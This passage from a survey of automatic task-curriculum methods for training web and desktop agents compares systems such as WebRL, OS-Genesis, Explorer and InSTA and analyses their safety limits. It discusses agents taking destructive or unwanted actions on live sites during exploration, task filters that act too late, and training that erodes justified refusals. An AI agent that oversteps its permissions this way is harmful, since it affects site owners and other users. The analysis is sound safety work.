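### Difficulty decides what survives

WebRL does not filter tasks by whether anyone should want them done. The critic predicts success, the feasibility check tests whether the site supports the task, and the reward model compares the result with the request. The only guidance on desirability is an instruction in GPT-4o's prompt to generate practical tasks that people might need in daily life. "Cancel Jennifer White's largest pending order" fits that description, since shop staff normally handle cancellations, but the agent cannot check whether this customer wanted her order cancelled.

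In one version of the paper, people manually remove tasks that are clearly unreasonable or impossible. The conference version includes a prompt for a model to check feasibility, and with a model doing this, the cycle doesn't require a person to look at the tasks between phases. Even a manual check for impossible tasks would have let the cancellation task through.

The designers know the first seeds because they come from an existing training set. But by phase 8, a task can be eight rewritings away from anything in that set. The rules about domain and names keep the task on the same website and among familiar customers and products, but they do little to limit what the agent must do to them.

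Using failures as seeds also creates a problem when the policy is right to refuse a task. Suppose that GPT-4o proposes deleting a customer's account and the policy, for good reason, declines. The reward model returns a 0 because the account still exists, and the deletion becomes a seed for more tasks like it. If the policy always declined, the critic would eventually score such tasks below 0.05 and they would disappear. If it declined half the time, they would stay in the band, and training would make the refusals less likely. Qi and colleagues do not report any such case, but the problem follows from the design, which treats refusal and inability the same way.

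All of this happened on private copies of websites, so a wrong cancellation harmed nobody. The later systems below also choose tasks by the agent's results, but they work on other software and use other signals.

### AutoGLM: the same cycle in a product

Zhipu AI, which had helped to develop WebRL, soon used it for a consumer product. In *AutoGLM*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) describe how a model rewrites failed tasks to be simpler or more complicated, and the critic filters the results. Tasks therefore still come from failures and are selected by predicted success, and they describe no other limit on the tasks.

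AutoGLM scored 55.2% on WebArena-Lite, 12 points more than WebRL's GLM-4-9B. But it also had a separate model for locating buttons on the screen, among other additions, so the difference is weak evidence of the curriculum's effect.

AutoGLM was also tested outside private copies. It completed 96.2% of 200 restaurant booking tasks on the real OpenTable website. On physical phones, it completed 89.7% of common tasks in seven Chinese apps, such as ordering a coffee, calling a taxi and commenting on a friend's post. Liu and colleagues write that AutoGLM underwent "training optimization" in their web test environments, including OpenTable, but they do not explain what this involved on the live site or what happened to the tables it booked. A restaurant that holds a table for a test can lose a real customer's booking, and selecting training tasks by difficulty does nothing to prevent this.

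### SEAgent: learning unfamiliar software

WebRL's proposer started with rough knowledge of what people do on a forum or in a shop. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to teach an agent desktop programs that may be unfamiliar to the proposer, so the system writes its own manual for those programs as it goes.

A judging model first describes the program's opening screen. From this description, the proposer, Qwen2.5-72B, writes a short guidebook and a first set of about 150 simple tasks. The policy attempts them. The judging model then reads each whole attempt, marks every step as useful or mistaken, and describes how the screen changed. The proposer uses these notes to extend the guidebook and write a harder set. Sun and colleagues put this as

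(*U*<sub>next</sub>, *I*<sub>next</sub>) = *M*(*U*, *I*, *J*, *C*)

where *M* is the proposer, *U* the guidebook, *I* the tasks, *J* the judgements and *C* the descriptions of changes. (*C* here has nothing to do with the distribution of users' tasks in PAE.) The next task therefore depends on what the agent has discovered about the program as well as on what it got wrong. If the policy opens a menu by accident, the contents can enter the guidebook and later become a task.

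Five specialist agents each trained for three phases on a different program, such as the image editor GIMP or the code editor VS Code, and their average success rate rose from 11.3% to 32.2%. A single agent that first imitated the specialists' successes and then practised on all five programs reached 34.5%, while one that practised on all five from the start reached 30.6%.

Sun and colleagues also re-ran WebRL's training method on the same starting model, which reached 21.8%. Both methods practised on tasks from SEAgent's proposer, so this result does not test WebRL's way of choosing tasks. The methods differed in the feedback they learned from, which was one mark per attempt for the WebRL version and a judgement on every step for SEAgent.

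Whether practice helped also depended on the judge. On VS Code, the policy scored 13.0% before training. It scored 11.6% after reinforcement learning with an ordinary open model as the judge, and 34.8% after the same method with Sun and colleagues' specially trained judge. Adding a penalty for repeating mistaken steps raised the score to 37.7%. Sun and colleagues didn't test the system without the guidebook or without the rising difficulty, so their experiments show that the whole system works but not how much the curriculum adds.

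Only the choice of program and the proposer's judgment of what is suitable limit the tasks. Sun and colleagues measured only whether the agent succeeded, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) later compared the agent's behavior on 140 safety test cases before and after practice.

### ACuRL: measuring difficulty instead of predicting it

WebRL's critic guesses how hard a new task will be. ACuRL, the system in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, instead has the agent attempt each current task several times and counts the successes. The success rate puts the task into one of three groups, and GPT-5 treats each group differently when it writes the next set:

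- For an easy task, it adds requirements or makes the task longer.
- For a medium task, it keeps the main skills and changes the situation or the user.
- For a hard task, it breaks the work into smaller tasks that each practise one skill.

For example, if the agent keeps failing to build a chart and put it on a slide, the next set might contain one task about selecting data and another about inserting a chart. WebRL would prompt GPT-4o for more tasks like the failed one and use the critic to select the manageable ones.

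GPT-5 wrote 256 tasks per round for each of six programs, including a spreadsheet, an email client and an astronomy viewer. Over three rounds, the agents gained 3 to 29 points on the program they practised with. The experiment on Impress, the slide program, also included the comparison that WebRL lacked. The agent's success rate before practice was 31.1%.

| Tasks used for practice on Impress | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
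|---|---|---|---|
| The first set only | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |
| A new set each round, without feedback | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| A new set each round, with feedback | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |

Practice on a fixed set of tasks stopped helping after the first round, which is consistent with WebRL and DigiRL. New tasks helped even when the proposer knew nothing about the agent's results. Feedback seems to add about four more points, but that gap was already there in round 1, when the agent had no earlier round to learn from. The version without feedback may therefore have had a worse task generator in other ways too. These results are solid evidence for using new tasks but weaker evidence for choosing them by past results.

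People checked 144 of the generated tasks and found 94% of them valid, meaning that they made sense and the agent could carry them out. Like WebRL's filters, this check did not cover whether the tasks were desirable. Before practice begins, the agent explores each program "without any constraints" to give GPT-5 material for tasks. The main safeguard is that each attempt runs in its own isolated Linux environment, so a deleted file or a badly chosen email setting does not carry over into the next.

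### RSIAgent: practising for one request

The systems described so far prepare an agent for requests that nobody has made yet. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a particular request and practises for it. Its model weights never change, and it stores what it learns in a written memory of procedures, scripts and warnings, much as SkillWeaver stores programs in a library.

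A curriculum agent reads the user's request, the memory and the results so far, and decides what to practise next. An actor attempts the practice task, and a verifier inspects the outcome without access to the actor's reasoning or memory. In the broad stage, up to four practice projects run at once, with a nominal budget of eight. In the deep stage, practice covers one task at a time and is meant to find hard cases, hidden constraints and weaknesses in the memory. This stage has no fixed length because the curriculum agent decides when to stop and can order more practice even after a success.

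The practice raised RSIAgent's partial-credit score on 82 offline tasks from OSWorld 2.0 from 71.97% to 78.98%, and the number of tasks it fully completed from 31 to 35. On Agents' Last Exam, another set of long computer tasks, its score rose only from 83.75% to 84.82%, and it completed one more of the 67 tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that their open models beat GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. But RSIAgent could see each test request while it practised, and its score without practice, 71.97%, was already close to Astra's.

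They compared the two stages on four tasks. Broad practice alone averaged 65.52%, deep practice alone 56.50%, and the two together 74.54%. On two of the tasks, the agent did worse after deep practice alone than with no practice. An agent that starts with the hard cases can apparently fill its memory with misleading lessons, although four tasks are too few to be sure.

Starting from a real request narrows the gap between *Ĉ*, the tasks an agent practises, and *C*, the tasks its users bring. But the request only loosely limits what the agent practises. One OSWorld 2.0 task is a railway booking, and useful practice for it could include booking the wrong train, cancelling the ticket and finding out which changes the system refuses. This is a sensible way to learn on an offline copy, but on a railway company's real website it would take seats from passengers, and the curriculum agent, not the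 user, would decide how often to repeat it.

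## Exploring first and writing the task afterwards

A proposer that works from a site's name or home page sometimes asks for things the site does not have, as Claude did when it proposed looking up cinema showtimes on OpenStreetMap. Other systems reduce this problem by having a script or an agent use the software without a task, then having a model write a task to fit the recorded actions. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this reverse task synthesis. The tasks fit the software better, but the first actions happen before there is a task for a filter to check.

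*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples that show the advantage of exploring first. Deleting the first post on a gaming forum is a plausible task, but it is not always possible. Finding out what Eric Bailey contributed to the "byteblaze" project is possible on one code-hosting site, but no model could propose it from the home page, because the name appears only deep inside the site.

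### How OS-Genesis turns a click into a task

The "OS" in the name suggests desktop operating systems, but Sun and colleagues built OS-Genesis for emulated Android phones and a Chrome browser. It works as follows:

1. A script goes through the buttons, links and text boxes of an app or website, clicking, typing and scrolling. It follows fixed rules, except that GPT-4o makes up suitable text for input fields.
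2. The software stores each step as a triple: the screen before, the action, and the screen after.
3. GPT-4o receives the triple, with a red box around the element that the script used, and writes a small instruction for that one step.
4. GPT-4o then considers what a user could do next and writes a larger goal that the step might serve.
5. A model, again GPT-4o, attempts the larger goal and produces a full trajectory.
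6. A reward model, which is GPT-4o with another prompt, scores the trajectory from 1 to 5. It receives the list of steps and the last three screenshots, and considers whether the attempt completed the goal and whether the steps made sense.
7. The policy learns to imitate the trajectories, and those with higher scores come up more often.

One of the resulting goals is to mark the recipe "Avocado Toast with Egg" as a favorite in Broccoli, a recipe app. Exploration could have produced this goal as follows. The script taps the recipe in a list, which opens its page. GPT-4o describes the step as "Tap 'Avocado Toast with Egg' to open the recipe". From the heart-shaped button on the new page, GPT-4o infers that a user might want to save the recipe, and it writes the larger goal. It then attempts that goal by opening the app, finding the recipe and tapping the heart.

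In this example, only the small instruction is sure to be possible, because the script has already done it. The script never tapped the heart button, so the larger goal is still a guess, though one based on a real screen. It would fail if the button did something else.

For websites, the prompt lists three kinds of goal: finding information, reaching a page, and modifying content or settings. The design therefore includes tasks that change the site's state.

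If *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of trajectory *i*, the training procedure draws that trajectory with probability

*P*<sub>*i*</sub> = *R*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ (sum of all scores)

Suppose three trajectories score 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities of being sampled are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, or about 56%, 33% and 11%. PAE would discard the two incomplete attempts. Sun and colleagues keep them because an unfinished attempt can still contain useful steps. But since the lowest score is 1, not 0, even a hopeless attempt can be sampled. If ten trajectories score 1 and one scores 5, the good one would be sampled only a third of the time.

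The scores agreed fairly well with human annotators' scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 on both phones and websites. But neither criterion covers side effects, so an attempt that efficiently deletes the requested file can score 5.

The small instructions are also useful in training. Let *s* be the screen, *h* the larger goal, *c* the history, *ℓ* the small instruction and *a* the action. The policy learns from two losses:

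planning loss = − Σ log [ *p*(*ℓ* | *s*, *h*, *c*) · *p*(*a* | *s*, *h*, *c*, *ℓ*) ]

action loss = − Σ log *p*(*a* | *s*, *c*, *ℓ*)

The planning loss trains the policy to work out the next step from the goal and then perform it. The action loss omits the goal and trains the policy to carry out a step from a given description.

### What acting first gained

Sun and colleagues compared OS-Genesis with two task-first methods. In one, GPT-4o wrote tasks from an app's or site's opening screen and some examples. In the other, it also wrote further tasks modelled on the first set. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B:

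| Training | AndroidWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89% | 7.47% |
| Task first | 6.25% | 7.05% |
| Task first, with further tasks | 9.82% | 5.39% |
| OS-Genesis | 17.41% | 10.79% |

These scores are out of date as measures of skill, but the comparison is still informative because the three trained agents started from the same model and OS-Genesis used no more trajectories (1,000) than the two task-first methods (1,000 and 1,500). On AndroidWorld, the OS-Genesis agent completed about 20 of 112 tasks, and the better task-first agent completed 11. On 241 WebArena tasks, the OS-Genesis agent completed 26 and the untrained model 18, while both task-first agents did slightly worse than the untrained model.

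The likely reason is that the task-first proposer was limited to the opening screen, while the script also reached functions behind it. In another comparison, agents learned less from GPT-4o's attempts at 500 human-written tasks than from the same number of attempts based on OS-Genesis goals. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of the human-written tasks did not fit the current state of the apps.

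### Exploring for longer

OS-Genesis guesses a goal from a single step. NNetNav lets a language model explore a website for up to 40 actions and then describes what the whole sequence achieved. The model receives the persona of a plausible user but no task.

Most long sequences of clicks achieve nothing in particular. With 20 possible actions on each page, there are 160,000 sequences of four actions. Murty and colleagues therefore check after every four actions whether the exploration so far amounts to a sensible task. A model writes an instruction that would explain the actions so far, and a model with a different prompt scores the match as 1 or 0. The software abandons the attempt if the score is 0; otherwise it saves the instruction and the actions as a demonstration and continues. A 12-step exploration can thus produce three demonstrations, each building on the last. The check relies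 on the idea that complex tasks are made up of simpler ones, so a sequence that makes no sense after four steps is unlikely to become a sensible task later.

Murty and colleagues explored 15 live websites and the five self-hosted WebArena sites, and collected more than 10,000 demonstrations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on different parts of this collection:

| Where the demonstrations came from | WebArena (copies) | WebVoyager (live sites) |
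|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| Self-hosted copies only | 16.3% | 28.1% |
| Live sites only | 9.5% | 35.2% |
| Both | 14.9% | 34.1% |

In this comparison, exploring only private copies of websites lowers scores on live sites by about seven points. Some of that difference probably comes from familiarity with particular sites, because the 15 live websites are the ones WebVoyager uses. The difference is still a reason for developers to explore the live web.

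NNetNav starts each exploration from scratch, so it often covers the same pages again. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) keeps a map of the pages found so far and a list of those still to explore. For each page, one agent looks for neighboring pages and writes tasks that involve reaching them. Another process writes tasks for the page itself. A strong agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then attempts every task up to three times. A task stays in the set if a judging model accepts an attempt. Any new page goes on the list of pages to explore.

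Cheaper models then attempt the surviving tasks, starting half the time from the relevant page and half from the home page. Starting on the relevant page lets a weak model practise the task without having to find the page first.

Go-Browse covered 100 pages on the WebArena copies and produced 3,422 different tasks and about 9,500 successful trajectories, for less than $1,000. After training on the successful trajectories, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 21.7% on WebArena. The same model scored 18.8% after training on NNetNav's data from those sites, a difference of about 24 tasks out of 812. Go-Browse shows that a task is possible by having an agent carry it out, which is stronger evidence than a model's prediction. But a task to delete a project would also pass this check, and the agent would delete the project in the process.

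### Changing the task along the way

*Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to Explorer-Zero, falls between the two orders. Its agent starts with a vague task and makes it more specific while browsing live websites. A proposer receives the home page, writes a broad task and takes the first action. A model given another prompt then chooses each further action and rewrites the task to fit what the agent has found. At the end, a model writes the final task from the complete list of actions, and a verifier decides whether the agent accomplished it. One attempt began as a search for the day's deals on Amazon and ended as a task to buy a particular router.

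This produced variety on a large scale. About 53,000 different starting tasks became 81,000 different final ones, and the verifier passed 94,000 of 175,000 attempts, with pages from 49,000 web addresses. But the verifier is not very reliable. In a sample of 100 attempts, it passed 53, and people judged 14 of those to be failures. At that rate, about a quarter of all the attempts it passed were failures.

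Pahuja and colleagues trained two small models on about 30,000 of the trajectories and tested them on 83 tasks on live websites. Qwen2-VL-7B's success rate rose from 14.5% to 19.3%, a gain of four tasks, and Phi-3.5V's rose from 2.4% to 18.1%. Most of *Fara-7B*'s training tasks later came from a similar process.

*Adapting Web Agents with Synthetic Supervision* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that both OS-Genesis and Explorer produce flawed training data. OS-Genesis writes goals after a single step, so some refer to things that do not exist. Explorer keeps changing the goal, so the early part of a trajectory may have little to do with the final task. The paper's system, SynthAgent, writes a specific task first and changes it only when it conflicts with the website.

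SynthAgent's exploration is more systematic than random clicking. On each page, a model sorts the elements into groups by function, such as search or order management. There are about six groups on an average page. The software tries up to two new elements from each group, and a model writes a task from each step, using a prompt adapted from OS-Genesis. An agent then attempts the task, and a repair starts if

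conflict = (something in the task does not exist) or (a needed detail is missing) or (the agent is stuck)

SynthAgent treats an agent as stuck when it takes three actions in a row without effect or repeats the same loop twice. It then repairs the task by adding missing details, correcting it to fit the page or simplifying it, while staying close to the original aim. In one case, the task was to sort search results for vitamin supplements by price and find the cheapest. The site did not open the expected subcategory, so SynthAgent changed the task to finding the cheapest product under "Health & Household".

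Afterwards, another prompt cleans up the trajectory. It can remove useless steps, swap two steps that do not affect each other, or discard the whole attempt. In one attempt, the agent clicked 19 times on a sorting control that did not work, and the cleaned version keeps only nine useful steps.

Wang and colleagues re-ran the earlier methods using the same model, GPT-4.1, to write and attempt the tasks. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each set of results. The Online-Mind2Web scores come from live websites and are averaged over three judging models.

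| Training data | WebArena (226 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.80% | 14.29% |
| Tasks written without exploring | 11.50% | 16.78% |
| OS-Genesis | 13.27% | 16.62% |
| Explorer | 4.44% | 8.44% |
| SynthAgent | 20.80% | 23.56% |

OS-Genesis beat tasks written without exploring by only four tasks on WebArena, and did not beat them on the live sites. This result is much weaker than what Sun and colleagues reported, and suggests that exploring first does not help much unless something also corrects the tasks guessed afterwards. When Wang and colleagues left out both the repairs and the clean-up, SynthAgent's WebArena score fell to 15.93%, so these two stages account for about 11 tasks of its 17-task lead over OS-Genesis.

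Explorer's poor result warrants more caution. In the re-run, 68.3% of its attempts hit the 30-step limit, and the average attempt took 20.5 steps. The successful trajectories that Pahuja and colleagues collected in the original study average 7.7 steps, and all end within 12. The re-run also added logins, which the original avoided, and Wang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system. Explorer's method may suit short tasks on public pages but fail on longer ones.

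### Searching a whole program

*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) applies exploration to desktop software and aims to cover a program's functions systematically. It searches depth-first, following one path through the menus to the end before it returns to try the next.

In an image editor, for example, the agent might open the "Colors" menu and find ten entries. It adds them to a list and takes the last one, which opens a dialog with further options, so it adds those too and continues from there. Before each new item, the software restarts the program and replays the actions that lead to that point. A feedback model then decides what happened:

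- If the action opened up new options, they go on the list.
- If it completed a function, the agent stores the steps as a skill, with a note on when to use it.
- If it failed, the agent gets a critique and tries again, up to a limit. After repeated failures, it records the function as one it cannot perform.

The agent writes larger tasks only after this, by combining skills it has found. It also adds the combinations that work to the skill collection. A small model learns to turn a request into a complete plan, so the agent does not have to plan again after every click.

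This search took 721 steps for the image editor GIMP and 210 for LibreOffice Writer, and cost roughly $20 to $50 per program with GPT-5. On long tasks in LibreOffice, OSExpert succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 8% for the best rival agents. In Tableau Public, an online tool for charts, the rates were 25% and 5%. The model that OSExpert runs on, Qwen-3-VL-8B, completed none of these tasks without the skills.

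These figures probably overstate what exploration would achieve in general. Liu and colleagues wrote the 113 test tasks themselves, and in the larger programs they explored only the parts most relevant to later tasks. On four groups of tasks from OSWorld, the gains were between zero and about four points.

When a request depends on a function that OSExpert's agent has listed as failed, the agent also reports this and stops. This cut the average time on the long GIMP tasks from 84 to 32 seconds. ZeroGUI's practice, by contrast, made its agent less likely to report that a task was impossible. A better agent may still be able to perform the functions on the list, because it records only what OSExpert's agent failed to do.

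### Why a filter on proposals comes too late

A harm filter checks proposed tasks, so when exploration comes first, the filter runs only after the first actions have been taken. Suppose a script exploring a shop's administration pages clicks "Delete customer" and then "Confirm". A model receives the screens and writes the task "Delete this customer's account", which the filter rejects. The task stays out of training, but the account has already been deleted.

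When an agent explores before its task is written, even an accurate task filter can't prevent harmful actions during exploration, because the agent has already taken them. ACuRL's exploration stage has this problem too. In task-first systems, a filter can remove tasks with a harmful purpose before an agent acts on them, although the agent can still press the wrong button during a harmless task.

Filtering out harmful tasks is also harder when tasks change. A filter could check Explorer's provisional task at the start, but it would have to check again after every revision and before the next action, because a check of the final description would come after the agent had finished. SynthAgent's repaired tasks would also need a new check, since approval of the original task does not cover the new version. In Go-Browse, a harm filter would have to run before the feasibility check, because that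 check carries out the task.

How much this matters depends on where the exploration takes place:

| System | Actions before the final task exists | Where it explored |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis | Scripted clicks, typing and scrolling | Emulated phones and a browser on test sites |
| NNetNav | Up to 40 actions in the role of a persona | 15 live websites and 5 self-hosted copies |
| Go-Browse | Exploration of each page and its neighbors | Self-hosted copies |
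| Explorer | The whole attempt, with a provisional task | Live websites |
| SynthAgent | Up to two elements from each group on a page | Self-hosted copies |
| OSExpert | A depth-first search of the interface | Desktop programs with restarts, and Tableau Public |

OS-Genesis, Go-Browse and SynthAgent gathered their data in environments that researchers can reset. OS-Genesis acknowledges that agents could disrupt a system, but sets the concern aside because all of its work took place in virtual environments. That reasoning is sound for its experiments, but would not apply to someone who ran the same script on a live site.

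SynthAgent's prompt for carrying out tasks includes a rule to stop if a task is harmful, but its prompt for exploration does not. On the content management site, its element groups include "Order Management" and "Admin Controls", and the software is designed to try elements from every group. This is a good way to find functions on a private copy, but on a real shop's system it could change customers' orders.

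OSExpert's restarts can clear unsaved changes in a local program, but restarting a browser does not undo changes that an online service has already saved. Its replays could repeat those changes. If publishing a chart led to 12 further options, the agent would publish it once to find them and again before trying each one, 13 times in all. The exploration prompts that Liu and colleagues printed contain no rule against destructive actions.

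On live websites, safeguards have to act before or during exploration. Pahuja and colleagues removed violent and explicit websites in advance and instructed the agent to stop at logins, payment requests and CAPTCHAs. These measures come early enough, but the instruction works only if the agent follows it, and many consequential actions, such as submitting a contact form, need neither a login nor a payment.

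The training data may not show what the agent did to a website while exploring. SynthAgent removes steps that do not serve the final task, which could include an accidental change to a setting. NNetNav replaces the agent's original actions with ones that better suit the instruction written afterwards, so its demonstrations can include clicks the agent never made and omit clicks it did make. To find out what happened, an assessor would need the original log of every action, including those from abandoned attempts.

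## Writing the rules for what may be proposed

When a model writes the tasks before the agent acts, the designer can limit them through the model's prompt. PAE, InSTA, WebRL and Explorer all have such limits. Most of the limits exist because without them the agent could not learn from the task or the evaluator could not mark it, although many look like safety rules.

### What the rules require

Zhou and colleagues gave Claude the same prompt for each of PAE's 13 live sites, changing only the site's name. Claude had to write tasks that a person could always complete, that took at least three to seven steps, and that did not require signing in or depend on the user's personal information, such as the current time or location. The evaluator also had to be able to judge each attempt from the last three screenshots and the answer. The prompt did not forbid tasks that would change the website.

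The prompt for the self-hosted forum and shop does have such a rule: "Do not propose tasks that involve making actual modifications to the websites." PAE therefore bars changes to private copies, where they would harm nobody, but not to live sites, where other people would see them. Zhou and colleagues do not explain why. The neighboring rules limit tasks to very basic functions and five steps, so this rule was probably meant to keep the tasks easy. They also dropped two other WebArena sites from the experiments because those sites could not support many attempts in parallel, so the rule was probably also meant to stop one attempt from changing what another would find.

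*Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, whose main limits protect other people. The proposer receives a website's address and writes one task of up to 20 words, or "N/A" to skip the site. It must skip adult or harmful sites, sites that require an account, and any site it is unsure about. Tasks must "not modify the state of the web", which rules out purchases, comments and new accounts. Trabucco and colleagues want to avoid filling the internet with model-written text or taking bandwidth from real users.

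WebRL removes tasks that the copied website cannot support. Pahuja and colleagues told Explorer's agent to stop at logins and payment requests, and also barred it from proposing tasks that need a login.

These rules are mainly meant to make tasks learnable and checkable, and to protect others. Where the designers give no reason for a rule, the purpose in the table is an inference.

| Rule | System | Main purpose | What could make it unnecessary |
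|---|---|---|---|
| At least three to seven steps | PAE, live sites | Learnable | A more capable agent |
| A person can always complete it | PAE, live sites | Learnable | Training in reporting failure |
| No sign-in | PAE, live sites | Learnable | An account for the agent |
| No actual modifications | PAE, forum and shop copies | Learnable | A separate copy for each attempt |
| The site supports the task | WebRL | Learnable | A more complete copy |
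| Three screenshots and the answer are enough | PAE, live sites | Checkable | An evaluator that sees more |
| No dependence on time or location | PAE, live sites | Checkable | Tasks that state both |
| Stop at a login or payment request | Explorer | Protects others | A private copy |
| No change to the state of the web | InSTA | Protects others | A private copy |
| Skip a site when unsure | InSTA | Protects others | A reliable check of the site |

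### Limits that last only as long as an obstacle

Much of the protection for live sites comes from the rule against signing in, because many shops require an account to buy something and most forums require one to post. PAE's agent had no accounts, so there was a practical reason for the rule, whether or not it was also meant to protect other users. If a later developer gives the agent an account, that reason disappears, and nothing else in the prompt forbids posting or buying.

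Pahuja and colleagues list stopping at logins as an ethical safeguard, but they also list login requirements as a limitation, because these leave them with too little data from some websites. A developer who used test accounts to collect that data would also weaken the safeguard. InSTA's login rule is less easily weakened, since Trabucco and colleagues also use it to keep agents away from social media and forums that contain personal information.

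PAE treats privacy as a question of what the site supports. Zhou and colleagues explain that a proposer needs to know what a site allows, and they give creating a forum post as an example of a supported action and checking other users' protected information as an unsupported one. On a badly secured site, an agent could check that information too, so this reason for excluding the task would no longer apply.

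WebRL's feasibility filter also depends on what the copied site supports. If the copied shop cannot issue refunds, the filter should remove refund tasks, but it should let them through once a developer adds that function. Tasks such as publishing a post or deleting a code project pass from the start if the copy supports them.

Some rules that improve learning can increase the risk to others. Explorer's prompts call for made-up names, numbers and personal information to make tasks more specific and realistic. If an agent submits these details through a live enquiry form, a business could spend time on a customer who does not exist.

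### Eight tasks for one shop

Suppose a proposer writes eight tasks for an online shop. Visitors can fill a basket, subscribe to the newsletter and write reviews without an account, but need one to buy, see past orders or request a refund. The agent has no account on the live shop. For WebRL and PAE's second prompt, the shop is a private copy where the agent is signed in and everything works except refunds. The answers below come from applying the written rules, not from running the proposers.

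| Task | PAE, live | PAE, copy | InSTA | WebRL | Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest kettle with four stars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report the cost of the last order | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Add a kettle to the basket | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Subscribe a made-up address to the newsletter | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Save a review as a draft | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
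| Publish the review | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buy the kettle | No | No | No | Yes | Up to checkout |
| Request a refund for a broken kettle | No | No | No | No | No |

The rule sets give the same result only for the first and last tasks, and they rule out the refund for different reasons. PAE's live prompt and Explorer rule it out because it needs a login, WebRL because the copy of the site has no refund function, and InSTA and PAE's copy prompt because it would change something. If the agent had an account and a working refund page, only InSTA and PAE's copy prompt would still rule it out.

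It is hard to say whether filling a shopping basket "modifies" a website. The shop's server may store the basket, and some shops reserve stock for it, but most people would not say that they had changed the website. Trabucco and colleagues' examples of forbidden changes are more serious. PAE's copy prompt allows a task to end on "a drafted post", which seems to permit writing a post, but saving the draft would leave a record on the server. A designer could avoid the ambiguity by naming actions, so that an agent may fill a basket but may not submit, subscribe, publish or pay.

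PAE's live prompt allows signing up for a newsletter and publishing a review because neither task needs an account and a screenshot can confirm both. The signup could send unwanted email to someone if the made-up address exists, and the review could mislead customers. The prompt rules out reading the cost of an order, even though this would change nothing on the site.

### What a read-only rule costs

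A read-only rule is the simplest way to prevent most of these problems, but it leaves the agent without practice at buying, posting and deleting, which users will want it to do. InSTA's most common task categories include news searches, recipe searches, product lookups and event schedules.

Some of the skill an agent learns from read-only tasks should carry over to tasks such as buying a kettle. It can practise searching, comparing products and choosing the right model without changing anything. But it gets no practice at filling in the delivery form, checking the total, noticing an unwanted subscription or deciding whether to confirm. A read-only agent may therefore be good at reaching the payment page and poor at what comes next, where mistakes are also the most expensive.

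Trabucco and colleagues' training results don't show how much agents lose by practising only read-only tasks. They trained agents on a mixture of 80% human demonstrations and 20% InSTA data. On two existing tests, these agents did about as well as agents trained on human demonstrations alone. On 500 demonstrations held out from InSTA, they chose the correct action about 150% more often than the agents trained only on human demonstrations. But the held-out demonstrations came from the same read-only proposer, so they are a poor test of purchases or posts. The results on the existing tests suggest that a modest share of read-only practice does no harm when human demonstrations supply the rest.

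PAE's rule against modifications is easier to justify on live sites than on private copies. On a copy, the researchers can undo a purchase or deletion, so the rule excludes useful practice and provides little protection. Giving each attempt its own copy would take more computing power but would remove the probable reason for the rule.

### Explorer's purchases stop at checkout

Explorer's router task seems to be the kind that a read-only rule would forbid. It started as a search for deals, but the agent changed it to finding and purchasing a deal with at least 30% off, chose the router and clicked "Buy Now". The verifier marked the attempt a success.

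The agent did not complete the purchase. Pahuja and colleagues tell the verifier to count a transaction as successful once the agent has added the product to the cart or reached the checkout, even if a login page then blocks it. They state that no actual transactions or bookings took place, and they monitored a subset of the trajectories for compliance with the websites' access policies. They do not report how often an agent continued past a point where it should have stopped. Not having an account or a card guards against purchases more strongly than the instruction does.

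Explorer's method therefore lets an agent practice most of a purchase at little risk to the shop, which is an advantage over InSTA's rule. But attempts that end before payment are labeled "buying" in the training data. This mismatch is probably common, because the prompt for writing final descriptions favors transactions and suggests verbs such as "buy" and "book".

This could matter when a user gives the trained agent a signed-in account with a saved card. The site may then not require a login or card details, which are the agent's two signals to stop. The prompt that Pahuja and colleagues used to train their small models also omits the instruction to stop at these signals. The agent might stop at the checkout, as it did in training, without buying the router, or it might continue into steps it has never practised. An accurate label, such as "take the router to the checkout and stop before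 payment", would at least teach it the difference between that request and a request to buy the router.

### Do proposers follow the rules?

Proposers break rules about feasibility. Claude wrote many impossible tasks for OpenStreetMap even though PAE's prompt required tasks that people could always complete. The cinema task asked for current showtimes, which seems to conflict with the rule against depending on the current time.

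InSTA prompts a language model to propose tasks that a user could reasonably accomplish. Trabucco and colleagues had people attempt the proposed tasks on 100 safe websites. These people could complete 75% of the tasks from Llama 3.1 70B, the model that wrote InSTA's full set, and 89% of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figure was only 54% for tasks that human annotators wrote from the same criteria, mainly because the annotators did not know the less popular sites.

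The designers' examples can contradict their rules and teach the proposer to write impossible tasks. Each InSTA prompt includes 16 examples drawn at random from a list of 100 that Trabucco and colleagues picked by hand. In part of the list, the tasks are shifted by one place and paired with the wrong sites, so the site for TED talks has a task about ocean temperatures, and the site of NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, has one about consumer behavior.

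Some of Explorer's published tasks also conflict with its rule against logins. Its examples include buying from Amazon and sharing an event on Twitter, both of which require signing in. The prompt for the final description does not repeat the rule, and the verifier accepts attempts that end at a login page, so nothing later in the process enforces it.

There is much less evidence on how well proposers follow the rules against changing websites. Trabucco and colleagues write that their prompt ensures passive tasks, but their two tests of the proposer measured which sites it skips and whether people can do the tasks, not how many tasks would change something. Zhou and colleagues report no such count for PAE's copies either. Proposers may well follow these rules better than the feasibility rules. Judging whether OpenStreetMap lists showtimes requires knowledge of the site, but the wording of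 a task like "post a review" is usually enough to show that it is not read-only. InSTA's examples, in which the agent has to find or retrieve something, should help too.

### Samples, templates and allowlists

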